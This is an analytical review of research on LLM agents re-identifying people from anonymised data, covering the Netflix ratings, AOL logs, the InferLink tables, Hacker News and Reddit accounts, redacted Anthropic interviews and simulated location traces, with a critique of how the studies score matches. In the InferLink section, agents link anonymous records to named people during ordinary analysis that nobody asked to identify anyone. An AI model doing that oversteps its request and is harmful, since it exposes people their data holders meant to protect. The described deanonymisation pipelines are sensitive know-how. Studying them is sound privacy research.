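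In file matching, people who did not propose the match usually make the final check, whereas an agent checks a candidate it chose itself. *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review* (2026) calls human review the de facto standard for judging linkage quality, though reviewing every pair in a large file is rarely feasible.

For the January study of Anthropic's interviews with scientists, Li added a human check, comparing each interview with the scientist's supposed publication on methods, results, timelines and the make-up of the team. The model had rated seven matches as very high confidence, and Li accepted six. In the seventh, the model had found papers by a similar group of authors on closely related work, but the project described in the interview was probably still under review, so there was no published paper to confirm the match.

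## Replaying classical linkage tests with agents

Agents have attempted two of the best-known re-identification problems, the Netflix ratings and the AOL search logs. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, by Myeongseob Ko and colleagues at Virginia Tech and the consultancy Accenture, reports both experiments and a third on small made-up tables. The Netflix and table experiments are closed-world tests, in which the agent receives a fixed file containing the right answer. The AOL experiment is an open-web test, in which the agent must search the web for candidates. All the models tested date from 2025.

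### The Netflix ratings

Ko and colleagues randomly drew three separate pools of 1,000 subscribers from the ratings Netflix released in 2006. For each target subscriber, they made a clue by copying two, four, six or eight ratings from that person's record and adding errors. Each rating had an even chance of moving up or down by a star, and each date moved by up to 21 days in either direction. The agent received the clue and the whole pool, and had to find the record the clue came from.

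The models, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, ran without web access in OpenHands, software that lets a model open files and run code in a closed environment. The researchers also ran Narayanan and Shmatikov's 2008 algorithm on the same pools and clues, once allowing dates to differ by up to 14 days and once by up to 21. The table shows the percentage of targets each method found, and the ± figures show how much the agents' results varied across the three pools.

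| Ratings in the clue | Algorithm, 14 days | Algorithm, 21 days | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.0 ± 0.7 | 97.3 ± 3.5 |
| 6 | 96.7 | 97.1 | 97.4 ± 3.8 | 93.1 ± 8.4 |
| 4 | 90.5 | 91.8 | 94.8 ± 2.2 | 97.3 ± 2.8 |
| 2 | 56.0 | 60.2 | 79.2 ± 5.0 | 53.3 ± 19.2 |

Anyone using the algorithm has to set its date tolerance, film weights and match threshold in advance. The agents were given no such numbers, only plain-language instructions to compare the films, ratings, dates and overall pattern, and they had to decide how much each should count. When several records fitted a two-film clue, GPT-5 usually chose between them using weaker evidence, such as which dates were closest. Claude 4.5 often left several candidates unresolved.

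The instructions told the agents which features matter, and both models may have read descriptions of the 2008 algorithm in training, so the agents did not have to invent the method from scratch.

GPT-5's lead with two ratings is also smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract compares GPT-5's 79.2 percent with 56.0 percent for the 14-day version of the algorithm. About a third of the dates were off by more than 14 days, so the 21-day version, at 60.2 percent, is the fairer comparison. Guessing may explain part of the remaining gap. The original algorithm reports no match unless one record is clearly ahead, whereas a model can always give its best guess. Since every target was in the pool, a wrong answer was scored no worse than no answer. If the researchers kept the algorithm's threshold, GPT-5 could have gained points by guessing where the algorithm reported no match.

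Claude 4.5's results with two ratings varied so much that three pools are too few to tell whether it is better or worse than the algorithm. If the ± figures are standard deviations, its scores on the three pools could have been about 34, 53 and 73 percent. With 1,000 targets in each pool, chance differences between targets would account for less than two points of that spread. Either the researchers tested far fewer targets, or Claude approached the task differently from one pool to the next. An agent that writes its own matching code could make one poor choice that affects every target in a run. GPT-5's results varied less, and a rough 95 percent confidence interval for its average, 67 to 92 percent, is entirely above the algorithm's 60.2 percent.

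The pools were much smaller than the file Netflix released, which covered 480,189 subscribers. A clue that produces only one false candidate in every ten searches of a 1,000-person pool would fit about 48 other people in the full file. The agents also never had to name anyone. The right answer was an anonymous number, and their instructions prohibited trying to identify real people.

### The AOL search histories

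For the AOL experiment, a Gemini agent received a person's searches and had to look for matching evidence on the web. Ko and colleagues kept histories with more than 200 searches and some indication of location. They then used a language model to remove any that seemed to contain the searcher's own name or a pasted résumé. This filter flagged any full name that could plausibly belong to the searcher unless it was clearly someone else's. It might well have removed the history of the Georgia widow whom reporters identified in 2006, since she had searched for several people with her surname. From the remaining histories, the researchers picked 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests.

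The agent found 10 people whose identities the researchers could corroborate by hand from public evidence. Some had made business searches that matched public registrations. Others had searched for an unusual project or competition that appeared in a published record, or had mentioned both a workplace and a revealing local detail in their searches.

The paper reports only a count of confirmed cases, not a 25 percent success rate, for two reasons. The researchers chose the 40 histories because they were rich in clues, so a typical history would probably be harder. AOL also never released its users' identities, so nobody knows how many of the 40 people an agent could have found, or how many of the other 30 histories led to a wrong name.

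Dividing by the number of histories in the log would not help either, because the agent tried only 40. The paper also reports that about 1,612,860 histories passed the first filter, which cannot be a count of people. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026) puts the AOL release at about 20 million searches by 650,000 users, enough for at most 100,000 histories of 200 searches each.

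Corroboration is also weaker than the check in the original case, where the widow herself confirmed that the searches were hers. The researchers looked for public evidence that matched the search history, but the agent had already used similar evidence to choose its candidate.

d'Entremont and colleagues found that most plausible matches can be wrong. They tested search data that Google must share with rival search engines under European law, and Google checked their matches against the names on users' accounts. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study. The team mostly started with people named in public sources, such as conference programmes, and used a Gemini model to look for searches that those people might have made. They targeted 98,501 people and proposed matches for 1,972. Google confirmed 93 of these, rejected 1,118 and could not settle the other 761. Even when a team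 member had reviewed the match before sending it, only 11 percent of those that Google could settle were right.

The ten AOL matches are probably much more reliable than that, because each AOL history had more than 200 searches, while the Google data contained only fragments of up to three related searches to protect users. The same team also tried to get from searches to a name, as in the AOL tests. They investigated 24 fragments or groups of fragments and came up with two names. They never learned whether either was right, because matches went to Google in batches of at least ten.

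### Linking records when nobody asked

Ko and colleagues built their third experiment, InferLink, to find out what makes an agent link two records. Each case has two made-up tables of ten records, one identified and one anonymous, and exactly one person appears in both. Each table has nine fields, five of which appear in both tables. Three of the shared fields are broad, and two are rare enough to single the person out.

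The shared fields contain one of three kinds of clue. Intrinsic clues describe the person's traits or habits, such as how often a customer gets refunds. Coordinate clues describe where someone was and when, such as visits to a restricted area. Hybrid clues combine the two.

For each kind of clue, the researchers made 20 pairs of tables and gave the agent three requests for each pair. In one example, the first is an ordinary request to find out whether customers who write reviews spend more in the long run. The second is to find any customer who appears in both the purchase records and the anonymous reviews. The third is to find a particular customer's anonymous record, given that customer's number.

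The table shows the percentage of cases in which the agent identified the person in both tables at any point in the conversation.

| Request | Kind of clue | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary analysis | Intrinsic | 45 | 15 | 80 |
| Ordinary analysis | Coordinate | 25 | 25 | 70 |
| Ordinary analysis | Hybrid | 50 | 0 | 80 |
| Find any overlap | Intrinsic | 65 | 80 | 90 |
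| Find any overlap | Coordinate | 40 | 90 | 85 |
| Find any overlap | Hybrid | 40 | 85 | 100 |
| Find a named target | Intrinsic | 75 | 95 | 100 |
| Find a named target | Coordinate | 60 | 65 | 95 |
| Find a named target | Hybrid | 80 | 95 | 100 |

Each figure is based on only 20 cases, so one case changes it by five percentage points, and small differences between kinds of clue mean little. The paper's appendix also gives o4-mini 50 percent instead of 40 for finding any overlap from hybrid clues. On ordinary requests, Claude 4.5 linked the person in 46 of the 60 cases and GPT-5 in eight, a difference much too large to be chance.

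When the models were asked to find a match, the results mostly show that they were willing to do it. They were clearly using the data, since a random guess at the matching pair would be right one time in a hundred, but a simple database query on the shared fields would probably do as well. Refusals were rare. The main exception was GPT-5, which fell from 90 to 65 percent because it declined five of the 20 requests to find a named target from coordinate clues. The researchers suspect it declined because combining places and times with a named person too closely resembled surveillance.

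The links that nobody requested are the more important result. A company could ask an agent a routine question about two files and get back the identity of someone the company had meant to keep anonymous. Screening requests for bad intent would not prevent this, because the company would not have intended to identify anyone.

However, in some of these tasks, linking the tables may have looked like the natural way to help. The researchers kept only scenarios in which the ordinary task needed both tables. In the customer example, one table has spending and the other has review activity. The obvious way to compare them is to match each customer's rows, so an agent that does this may simply be following the request.

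GPT-5's results suggest that linking the person was rarely necessary. It averaged 0.87 out of 1 for completing the ordinary tasks and linked the person in 13 percent of cases, while Claude 4.5 averaged 0.97 and linked the person in 77 percent. Linking might explain some of Claude's higher score, but the score measures only task completion, not the quality of the analysis. Only one person appears in both tables, so matching customers row by row would give a single data point, which cannot show whether reviewers spend more. Adding a privacy instruction made such links much rarer but reduced task completion somewhat.

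A match between two tables of ten is also less convincing outside the benchmark. Suppose the shared details fit one person in 10,000. In a table of ten, the right person would almost always be the only one who fits, but in a city of a million, about 100 people would fit.

Now suppose each table lists ten people drawn at random from that city. On average, 10 × 10 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0001 people will be in both. There are 100 possible pairs between the tables, so an average of 100 × 1/10,000 = 0.01 pairs will match by chance. A matching pair is therefore about 100 times as likely to be two different people as the same person.

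Real files often overlap far more than this, because organisations usually compare files about the same customers or staff. But an agent would need some idea of the overlap before it could trust a match. The InferLink researchers made sure that one person was in both tables, so the benchmark measures how readily a model connects two records, but not how often the connection would be right in real data.

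Newer models would probably be better at the matching itself, but it is harder to predict how often they would link people without being asked, because more capable models do not necessarily do this more often. GPT-5 found an overlap on request an average of 85 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for o4-mini, but it made unrequested links 13 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for o4-mini.

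### Birth date, sex and postcode on the open web

None of these experiments gives an agent the birth date, sex and postcode that Sweeney used. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published test that gives an agent records with these three fields and only the open web to search.

Two studies from September 2026 combine language models with a fixed set of candidates instead. *PrivMeSA* (2026) uses a model to extract details such as demographics, vital signs and the main complaint from messages about an emergency patient. It counts how many of the 205,504 patients in a de-identified hospital registry match these details, and treats ten or fewer matches as re-identification. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) uses models to extract clues from clinical summaries and rank candidates in a database. It produces a shortlist that contains the true patient with a chosen level of confidence.

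The closest open-web test uses location data. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, recruited 43 people in Switzerland who agreed to let agents try to identify them. The researchers simulated three weeks of phone location data around each person's real home and workplace, if they had one. The agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the coordinates and could search the web. They named 19 people and got 18 right. Each attempt took an average of 17 minutes and cost $2.24.

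The researchers had searched the web themselves and judged that 25 of the 43 people were identifiable. The agents identified 18 of those 25, or 72 percent. In two of the seven cases they missed, an agent had found the right name but decided that the evidence was too weak.

Like Sweeney's, this test has records without names, details that appear beside names elsewhere, and verified identities to check against. But coordinates that pick out a house are close to an address, which is a direct identifier. Nineteen participants were listed in a public residential register, and the agents identified them more readily than people with little online presence. Thees and colleagues compare their results with a 2007 study by John Krumm, who used real location data from 172 drivers and a free online directory, and could name only about 5 percent of the drivers. The agents had many more sources to search,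 but their simulated data may also have been cleaner than real phone data.

An agent given only a birth date, sex and postcode would probably do much worse with most people, because these details make poor search terms. It would probably do best with people like Weld, whose birth date and home town were already public.

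## Agents tracing pseudonymous accounts and redacted interviews

In the Swiss test, the agents used coordinates to find particular buildings. A forum account rarely reveals an address, but someone who posts for years may mention an old employer, a university and a home town. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tests how often such remarks are enough to identify the person. In one test, an agent with access to the open web tried to identify the person behind an account without a name. The other tests involved matching profiles within fixed sets.

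### From an account to a name

For ground truth, the researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose public bios linked to their LinkedIn pages. Most people use their real names on LinkedIn, a professional networking site.

A language model summarised each user's posts. It removed the user's name, usernames, personal web addresses and code repositories, and replaced the names of projects the user had founded with general descriptions. It kept universities, local businesses and the names of colleagues, because searching for any of these would lead to something other than the user. The agent used the edited summary to search the web.

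It correctly identified 226 people (67 percent), misidentified 25 and abstained on 86. These add up to 337, one fewer than the number of users tested. Precision was 90 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 86 to 93 percent).

The agent did less well in two smaller tests on Reddit. One used 25 people who posted about academic life under usernames that revealed their real names. After the researchers removed the names, the agent identified 13 people and got five wrong. The other test used 36 software engineers who had posted their LinkedIn address when asking for comments on their résumés. The agent identified nine, got one wrong and abstained on the other 26. Lermen and colleagues suggest that many of the engineers had discussed only general topics, without mentioning distinctive employers or projects. Recall ranged from 25 to 67 percent across the three groups, although all of them had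 made their identities public.

### From a name to an account

The researchers built a closed-world test from 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 active Hacker News accounts, because an open-web test cannot separate the agent's contribution from the search engine's. This time the name was known and the task was to find the account, as it would be for a stalker or an employer who wants to know what a particular person posts. Every LinkedIn user in the test had an account in the pool.

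The method has four stages, most of which have a counterpart in file matching. In the *extract* stage, a language model writes a short biography from each user's posts and bio, and another from each LinkedIn page. The biographies make the two sources comparable, as shared columns do for a pair of files. In the *search* stage, an embedding model finds the 100 user biographies closest in meaning to a given LinkedIn biography. Like blocking, this avoids having to examine every pair closely.

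The *reason* stage resembles clerical review. A cheap model picks the best candidate from the shortlist or rejects them all, and a stronger one, GPT-5.2, examines the chosen pair. The last stage, *calibrate*, scores each match for confidence and drops matches below a threshold. Raising the threshold improves precision but lowers recall.

For comparison, the researchers adapted Narayanan and Shmatikov's Netflix algorithm to 332 fixed attributes, such as cities, employers and programming languages, giving more weight to rare ones. Even this classical method relied on a language model to pick out the attributes from the Hacker News posts. The table shows the percentage of the 987 people whose accounts each method found at three levels of precision.

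| Method | 90% precision | 98% precision | 99% precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adapted Netflix algorithm | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Embedding search alone | 26.3 | 16.1 | 4.4 |
| Search, then reasoning at low effort | 55.0 | 44.8 | 36.0 |
| Search, then reasoning at high effort | 54.2 | 50.0 | 45.1 |

The Netflix algorithm ranked the right account first for 5.1 percent of people, but its scores could not distinguish those correct matches from its mistakes. It could identify only one person at each of the three precision levels. Embeddings did much better, probably because a biography can include details that no list of 332 attributes would cover.

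The tenfold rise in recall from 4.4 to 45.1 percent overstates what reasoning adds. The 4.4 percent is 43 people, and a single error among them would have pushed precision below 98 percent, so the figure depends on where the search's first error occurred. At 98 percent precision, which allows three errors, the search's recall is nearly four times as high. Reasoning roughly tripled recall at that level and doubled it at 90 percent precision.

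The 45.1 percent figure is also somewhat fragile, because it represents about 445 correct matches and at most four wrong ones. Elsewhere the paper reports 33.0 percent for what appears to be the same task, and a few wrong matches made with high confidence could account for the difference.

The table also does not separate the effect of reasoning from that of calibration. The search-only method based its confidence on the gap between the two best candidates, as the Netflix algorithm did, while the reasoning methods used GPT-5.2's own estimate. Some of the gain at 99 percent may therefore come from choosing better which matches to drop.

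### When the only clues are films

The researchers also built a test closer to the original Netflix problem. They took 9,781 Reddit users who had posted in 2024 in the site's main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones, such as one for horror films. They treated each person's posts in the main forum as one account and their posts in the smaller forums as another, then tried to match the two. A language model reduced the posts to film titles, estimated ratings, dates and what the user had said about each film.

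At 99 percent precision, the full method matched 2.8 percent of users, and the Netflix algorithm matched none. Recall rose steeply with the number of films a user mentioned in both halves.

| Films mentioned in both halves | Users | Recall at 90% precision (%) | Recall at 99% precision (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4 | 2.5 |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2 | 7.1 |
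| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1 | 17.0 |
| All users | 9,781 | 8.5 | 2.8 |

Even with ten shared films, recall was much lower than Narayanan and Shmatikov reached with eight ratings copied from the target's own record. In this test, the two halves came from separate conversations, and each mentioned films that the other did not. The researchers also excluded users whose halves had no film in common, so recall among all users of these forums would be even lower.

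Ordinary conversation is much more revealing than talk about films. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later half, at least a year apart, and hid the later halves among 10,000 candidates. The full method matched about a third of the users at 99 percent precision, roughly twice as many as embedding search alone. Each user had made at least 100 comments on each side of the gap, and these could reveal a town, a job or an illness.

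Both Reddit tests link one set of posts to another without identifying anyone by name. Such a link exposes a person only if one of the accounts already leads to a name. The tests may also be easier than linking two real accounts, because someone who opens a second account to avoid recognition is likely to use it differently.

### The redacted interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that an AI system had conducted with professionals about how they use AI. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. The participants included 125 scientists, who had each described a recent research project from first idea to final result. Some had also admitted doubts about their own technical skills or criticised colleagues. Researchers in four studies have since tried to identify the participants.

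| Study | Interviews searched | Matches accepted | Reason for accepting a match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned published work | 6 | Li compared the interview with the publication |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 | The researchers compared the interview with the person's academic profile |
| Ko and colleagues | The scientists' interviews | 6 | Several clues agreed with public evidence |
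| *AgentDoxx* | All 1,250 | 43 | Repeated runs named the same person |

None of these is a verified success rate, because the published data does not include the participants' identities. As with the AOL searches, the researchers could judge only how well a candidate fitted. In the study by Lermen and colleagues, the agent named 11 people, and the researchers rejected two whose profiles contradicted the interview, but a wrong candidate with no visible contradiction would have passed this check.

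The studies also count different things. Li matched interviews to publications. Some were theses, which have a single author, but a paper with five authors leaves five candidates unless the interview shows which of them was speaking. Lermen and colleagues report 50 percent more matches than Li, but they also searched more interviews, and their match rate was almost the same, at 27 percent compared with Li's 25 percent. Both rates exclude scientists who had not discussed earlier work. Of all 125 scientists, Lermen and colleagues matched 7 percent and Li matched 5 percent.

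Ko and colleagues could not tell whether the six people they identified were the same ones Li had identified, because neither study disclosed names. In one case, their agent found a public profile that described a scientist's research philosophy in nearly the same words as the interview.

The figure of 43 comes from the preliminary study in *AgentDoxx*. On its first pass through the 1,250 interviews, the agent gave 124 confident answers. Of these, 61 named people, three named businesses, and 60 named Anthropic's dataset because the agent had found the interview online. The researchers reran those 60 interviews, and the agent named a person in 11 of them.

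The researchers then repeated the search for these 72 interviews. For 42, at least three of four runs agreed on the person, and a different search method added one more match. The 30 that failed this test show that a single confident answer can be unreliable. But repeating the search cannot catch a mistake the agent makes every time. If a participant has no web page and a colleague with a similar job has a detailed one, every run may find the colleague.

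The 43 matches are 3.4 percent of all the interviews. Scientists were easier to match than the general workforce, and only three of the 43 were creative professionals. This fits the results for professors among the synthetic interviews.

Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release and suggested withdrawing the data, at least temporarily, and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to publication of their transcripts and knew to leave out identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li points out that the interviewer had assured members of the general workforce that nobody would attribute their answers to them personally.

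### One name from thirty chats

People also reveal details about themselves when they use chatbots. Ko and colleagues used a model to choose 30 sessions that raised privacy concerns from 1,916 ChatGPT sessions from their own research group. They masked names, email addresses and file paths, then gave all 30 sessions to an agent with web search. The agent identified one person. Clues to a place and an employer narrowed the search to a group, and the person's research topic, publications and career dates identified them within it.

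The researchers knew that the sessions came from at most 12 people, and the agent named one of those people. That is good evidence that it found the right group. But the researchers had no record of who wrote which session, so they could not confirm from the membership list alone that the agent had picked the right member. From the other conversations, the agent could describe only a broad group of candidates.

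### Why an attribute is not yet a name

Many studies of language models and privacy stop at inferring personal attributes such as age, occupation or home town. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced AutoProfiler, a system that collects these attributes from a pseudonymous account. One agent plans the work, another fetches posts, a third infers attributes and a fourth resolves contradictions. In an invented example modelled on real posts, a remark about fitting into a small sports car is a clue to the user's height.

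The researchers ran AutoProfiler on 250 Reddit users, who had posted an average of 857 times each in five months, and it inferred about 86 attributes per person. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 attributes. The system had rated its confidence in nearly all of these at four or five out of five, and the two researchers agreed with every attribute rated that highly. However, they did not know who the users were, so a false attribute could pass the check if the user had lied convincingly.

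A stricter test used 220 Twitter accounts with known owners. With GPT-4, the attributes AutoProfiler inferred were right 86 percent of the time for celebrities, 88 percent for privacy researchers and 90 percent for doctoral students. Finding a person usually takes several attributes. If each is right 90 percent of the time and the errors are independent, four attributes will all be right only 66 percent of the time, so a search that requires all four to match would miss the right person in about a third of cases.

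Even correct attributes usually fit more than one person. Fewer than 5 percent of the Reddit users had revealed a direct identifier. Du and colleagues searched LinkedIn by hand for the ten users whose attributes seemed most identifying. Nine had between two and five possible matches. The tenth had one, matched on location, occupation, education and gender, and the person's age and language also fitted.

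Barth-Jones's objection to the Weld match also applies to that tenth user. LinkedIn does not list everyone, so someone without a page could fit the same description, and the researchers had no ground truth to check the match against.

Less active users were harder to narrow down. A further search covered five users at each of seven levels of activity. Users with fewer than 300 comments matched about 88 LinkedIn profiles, while those with more than 800 still matched about ten.

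AutoProfiler's profiles did allow people to be identified by name in one experiment. The researchers gave GPT-4 the profiles AutoProfiler had built of the 100 most-followed people on Twitter, told it that each was a well-known public figure and asked who they were. It was right 92 percent of the time, even though names and places had been masked in the tweets used to build the profiles. Famous people form a small candidate pool, and GPT-4's training data already included a great deal about them.

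### What an attempt costs

Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 for each profile their agent investigated, and less than $2,000 for all their open-web experiments. At those prices, each correct name in the Hacker News test cost about $1.50 to $6, including failed attempts. Li spent less than 50 cents and about four minutes on each attempt, but repeated the searches until they produced no new strong matches. The Swiss location test had costs in the same range.

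AutoProfiler took about 30 seconds and 59 cents to profile a Twitter account. Du and colleagues estimate that a person would need an hour, at a cost of $30. The comparison covers only collecting attributes, and someone would still have to find the account holder's name.

None of these prices includes checking the answers. An attacker who pays for 250 names at 90 percent precision will get about 25 wrong ones without knowing which they are. The attacker must then either have people check the names or accept the risk of harming the wrong people.

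### Do pseudonyms still protect people?

Lermen and colleagues conclude that pseudonymity "does not provide meaningful protection online". They argue that pseudonyms protected most people because unmasking them took more effort than it was worth, and that agents have removed this obstacle.

The main objection is that the people in their tests were not hiding. Someone who links an account to a LinkedIn page has little reason to be vague about employers or projects in other posts, and deleting the link afterwards does not make those posts any vaguer. Everyone in the main tests also had a public page to find. A whistleblower might avoid posting such details and might not have a public page.

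The researchers accept that their recall may be too high for this reason. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still carry over to other users, because a well-calibrated attacker abstains when the evidence is weak. But even if it does, precision will fall as recall does. The Hacker News agent named the wrong person for 7.4 percent of users. If it correctly identified only 10 percent of more careful users and named the wrong person at the same rate, 57 percent of the names it gave would be right. The wrong-guess rate also varied across the researchers' own samples. It was 20 percent for the Reddit academics and 3 percent for the software engineers, though both groups were small.

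The participants in the Anthropic interviews more closely resemble the people the claim is about, since they had not linked their transcripts to their names. Only 3.4 percent produced a consistent match. That figure cannot be compared directly with the 67 percent from Hacker News, because an interview contains far less text than years of posts and the agent ran on a small model, GPT-5.4-mini. A stronger model would probably have found more people.

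The best evidence against the objection comes from *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 24 November 2026), which tested models with no web search and no list of candidates. One of the researchers had helped run the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning and had its 15,136 unpublished peer reviews, along with the reviewers' names. Claude Fable 5.2 read one review at a time and named the right reviewer for 55 percent of them. These reviewers had done nothing to link themselves to the reviews and had good reason to expect anonymity.

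However, they had published research under their own names, and models learn from such work. The same study shows how much prior exposure to a person's writing matters. Fable 5.2 also named the username behind 31 percent of recent Reddit comments, and 69 percent when the user had posted more than 500 times in that forum over the previous year. The researchers had it rate its familiarity with each username and ran the test five times. It was right every time for 93 percent of comments by the users it rated most familiar, but for only 0.4 percent of comments by those it rated completely unfamiliar.

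These comments already appeared on Reddit beside their usernames, which are not legal names. The danger arises when the same person also writes elsewhere anonymously or under another name. Someone who has written little in public is fairly safe from this kind of recognition, although an agent with web search might still find them through facts they mention.

Desai and colleagues used a different method, so their study is not a replication of the Hacker News test. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent one. An exact replication would be difficult because Lermen and colleagues withheld their code and data to prevent misuse.

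Daniel Paleka, one of their co-authors, makes a narrower claim in CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online*. He says that people can no longer rely on a pseudonym if their safety depends on nobody spending hours or days investigating them. The evidence supports this narrower claim better. Agents can now cheaply do much of what a patient investigator could do, which puts people at risk if they have left enough clues. Nobody has measured how many pseudonymous users have done so.

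## Scoring a re-identification test

An agent can respond to a record with the right name, a wrong name or an abstention. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish wrong names from abstentions. Suppose two agents each try to identify 100 people and get 50 right. The first abstains on the rest, while the second gives wrong names. Both are 50 percent accurate, but the first has a precision of 100 percent and the second 50 percent.

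### The cost of a wrong name

If an agent names the wrong person, that person may be blamed for a stranger's posts and never learn why. As d'Entremont and colleagues note, incorrect claims of re-identification can cause harm just as correct ones can. The US Supreme Court considered a related error in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, where a credit bureau had compared only names and flagged customers as possible matches for people on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers.

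*ProfileFoundry* (2026) cites that case as the motivation for a test called MatchDesk. A model compares a fictional customer's file with a screening alert and answers "match", "no match" or "escalate". Two of the three models tested recognised all 100 clear matches, so a test with only those cases would have given them the same score. But in 160 cases with too little evidence for a match, one of the two declared a match once and the other 61 times.

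How sure an attacker needs to be depends on how much a mistake would harm them. If a wrong name harms the attacker nine times as much as a right name benefits them, giving a name is worthwhile only when it is more than 90 percent likely to be right. An attacker who doesn't care about harming strangers has no reason to withhold a guess, so a test should report the number of wrong names separately, even if a careful attacker would have withheld most of them.

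### Deciding which names are right

Precision also depends on how the scorer compares names. *AgentDoxx* accepts an answer if its Jaro-Winkler similarity to any accepted form of the speaker's name is at least 0.80 out of 1. This allows for nicknames and small spelling errors, but it is lenient enough to accept "John Stone" for "John Smith", which scores 0.88. Few wrong guesses are likely to be that close, so the effect is probably small. By contrast, the strict rule in the Personal Genome Project study wrongly rejected "Jim" for James.

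Some answers cannot be checked. In the Google search test, 761 matches remained unsettled, often because the searcher had not signed in. Precision was 5.7 percent when d'Entremont and colleagues left out the searches that Google could not attribute, and 4.7 percent when they counted those as wrong. Counting them all as right would have raised it to 43.3 percent.

The choice of how to count unsettled matches could even have reversed the study's conclusion. The researchers had set a limit of 0.47 percent on the share of targets whom one team could correctly identify, based on regulators' standards and the assumption that five teams would attack the data. The confirmed share was 0.094 percent, well below the limit, but counting every unsettled match as right would have raised it to 0.867 percent. It is very unlikely that all of them were right, given how few of the settled matches were. If the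 unsettled matches were right as often as the settled ones, the share would be about 0.15 percent.

### Recall at a fixed precision

A stricter confidence threshold raises precision but lowers recall, so a scorer can compare methods fairly by fixing the precision and counting how many people each method identifies at that level.

Suppose an agent proposes names for 1,000 identifiable people and gives each name a confidence score. The scorer sorts the names by confidence, highest first, and counts the correct ones from the top down. If 99 of the top 100 are right, recall is 9.9 percent at 99 percent precision. If 450 of the top 500 are right, recall is 45 percent at 90 percent precision. The scorer reports the longest list that meets the chosen precision.

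The Google test shows why both precision and the share of targets identified matter. When a team member reviewed each match before submitting it, the team correctly identified 0.045 percent of its targets, and 11.3 percent of the matches that Google could settle were right, or about eight wrong names for each right one. When the Gemini model's proposed matches went straight to Google, the share of targets identified rose to 0.122 percent, but precision fell to 5.2 percent, or about 18 wrong names for each right one. The two processes had different targets, so review may not explain the whole difference.

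One weakness of recall at a fixed precision is that the scorer chooses the cut-off using the correct answers, which an attacker doesn't have. The measure also requires a confidence score for every name. Lermen and colleagues report that their web-search agent gave only one combination of precision and recall, so they could not see how many people it would have found at a stricter setting.

### When most targets have no match

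In most of the tests described so far, every target had a match to find. Every Netflix clue came from a record in the pool, every LinkedIn user had a Hacker News account, and every *AgentDoxx* speaker had a web page. Real targets may have none, in which case abstaining is the only right answer. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for how this affects precision:

precision = pT / (pT + pF + (1 − p)G)

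Here p is the share of targets who have a match. Among targets with a match, T is the share the method names correctly, and F is the share it names wrongly. Among targets without a match, G is the share for whom it gives any name.

Suppose T is 0.45, F is 0.005 and G is 0.01, rates chosen to represent a cautious and fairly successful method. The table shows what would happen with 100,000 targets.

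| Targets with a match | Right names | Wrong names, target has a match | Wrong names, target has no match | Precision (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 45,000 | 500 | 0 | 99 |
| 1 in 10 | 4,500 | 50 | 900 | 83 |
| 1 in 100 | 450 | 5 | 990 | 31 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 45 | 0.5 | 999 | 4 |

The method is equally good in every row, but precision falls because there are fewer people to find and more chances to name someone wrongly. The same thing happened in the hospital example, where an incomplete register nearly tripled the number of misidentified patients.

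G is the share of people with no match whom a method still links to someone, so a test can measure it only if it includes such people. Narayanan and Shmatikov checked for such false links by deleting the target's record and searching again. In the North Carolina voter test, G ranged from 1.0 to 8.8 percent.

There is much less evidence for agents on the open web. The Swiss location test comes closest, because its researchers judged 18 of the 43 participants to be unidentifiable. The agents gave one wrong name in the whole test, so they misidentified at most one of those 18. But 18 people are too few to distinguish a G of 1 percent from one of 20 percent.

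### The claim about one target in 10,000

Lermen and colleagues report that their method still works when matches are extremely rare. They reused the Reddit users whose comments they had split into an earlier and a later half, and added 5,000 users whose later halves were not in the pool. They measured T, F and G, then put smaller and smaller values of p into the formula. Even with one match per 10,000 targets, they found a recall of at least 9 percent at 90 percent precision.

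The test was too small to establish this. With p at 0.0001 and T at 0.09, pT is 0.000009. For precision to be 90 percent, the terms for wrong names can total at most a ninth of that, or 0.000001, so G has to be about one in a million or lower. But if the method had named someone for one of the 5,000 users without a match, G would have been 0.0002 and precision about 4 percent.

The formula can therefore give 90 percent only if the method named nobody for any of the 5,000. G is then zero and p cancels out, leaving T / (T + F). This probably explains why the reported recall levels off at about 9 percent as matches become rarer. That 9 percent would be the share of users with a match who scored higher than every user without one, which does not depend on p.

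If a test finds no errors among 5,000 people, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.0006, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, precision would be 0.000009 / (0.000009 + 0.0006), or 1.5 percent. Among a million targets, 100 would have a match. The method would correctly name nine of them and give wrong names for about 600 other people.

The paper does not make this calculation. Its appendix derives the formula but does not consider how uncertain the estimate of G is. The researchers do warn that results for small values of p vary widely and that accurate estimates would require many repeated runs. They give this as one reason for leaving their strongest method out of this test.

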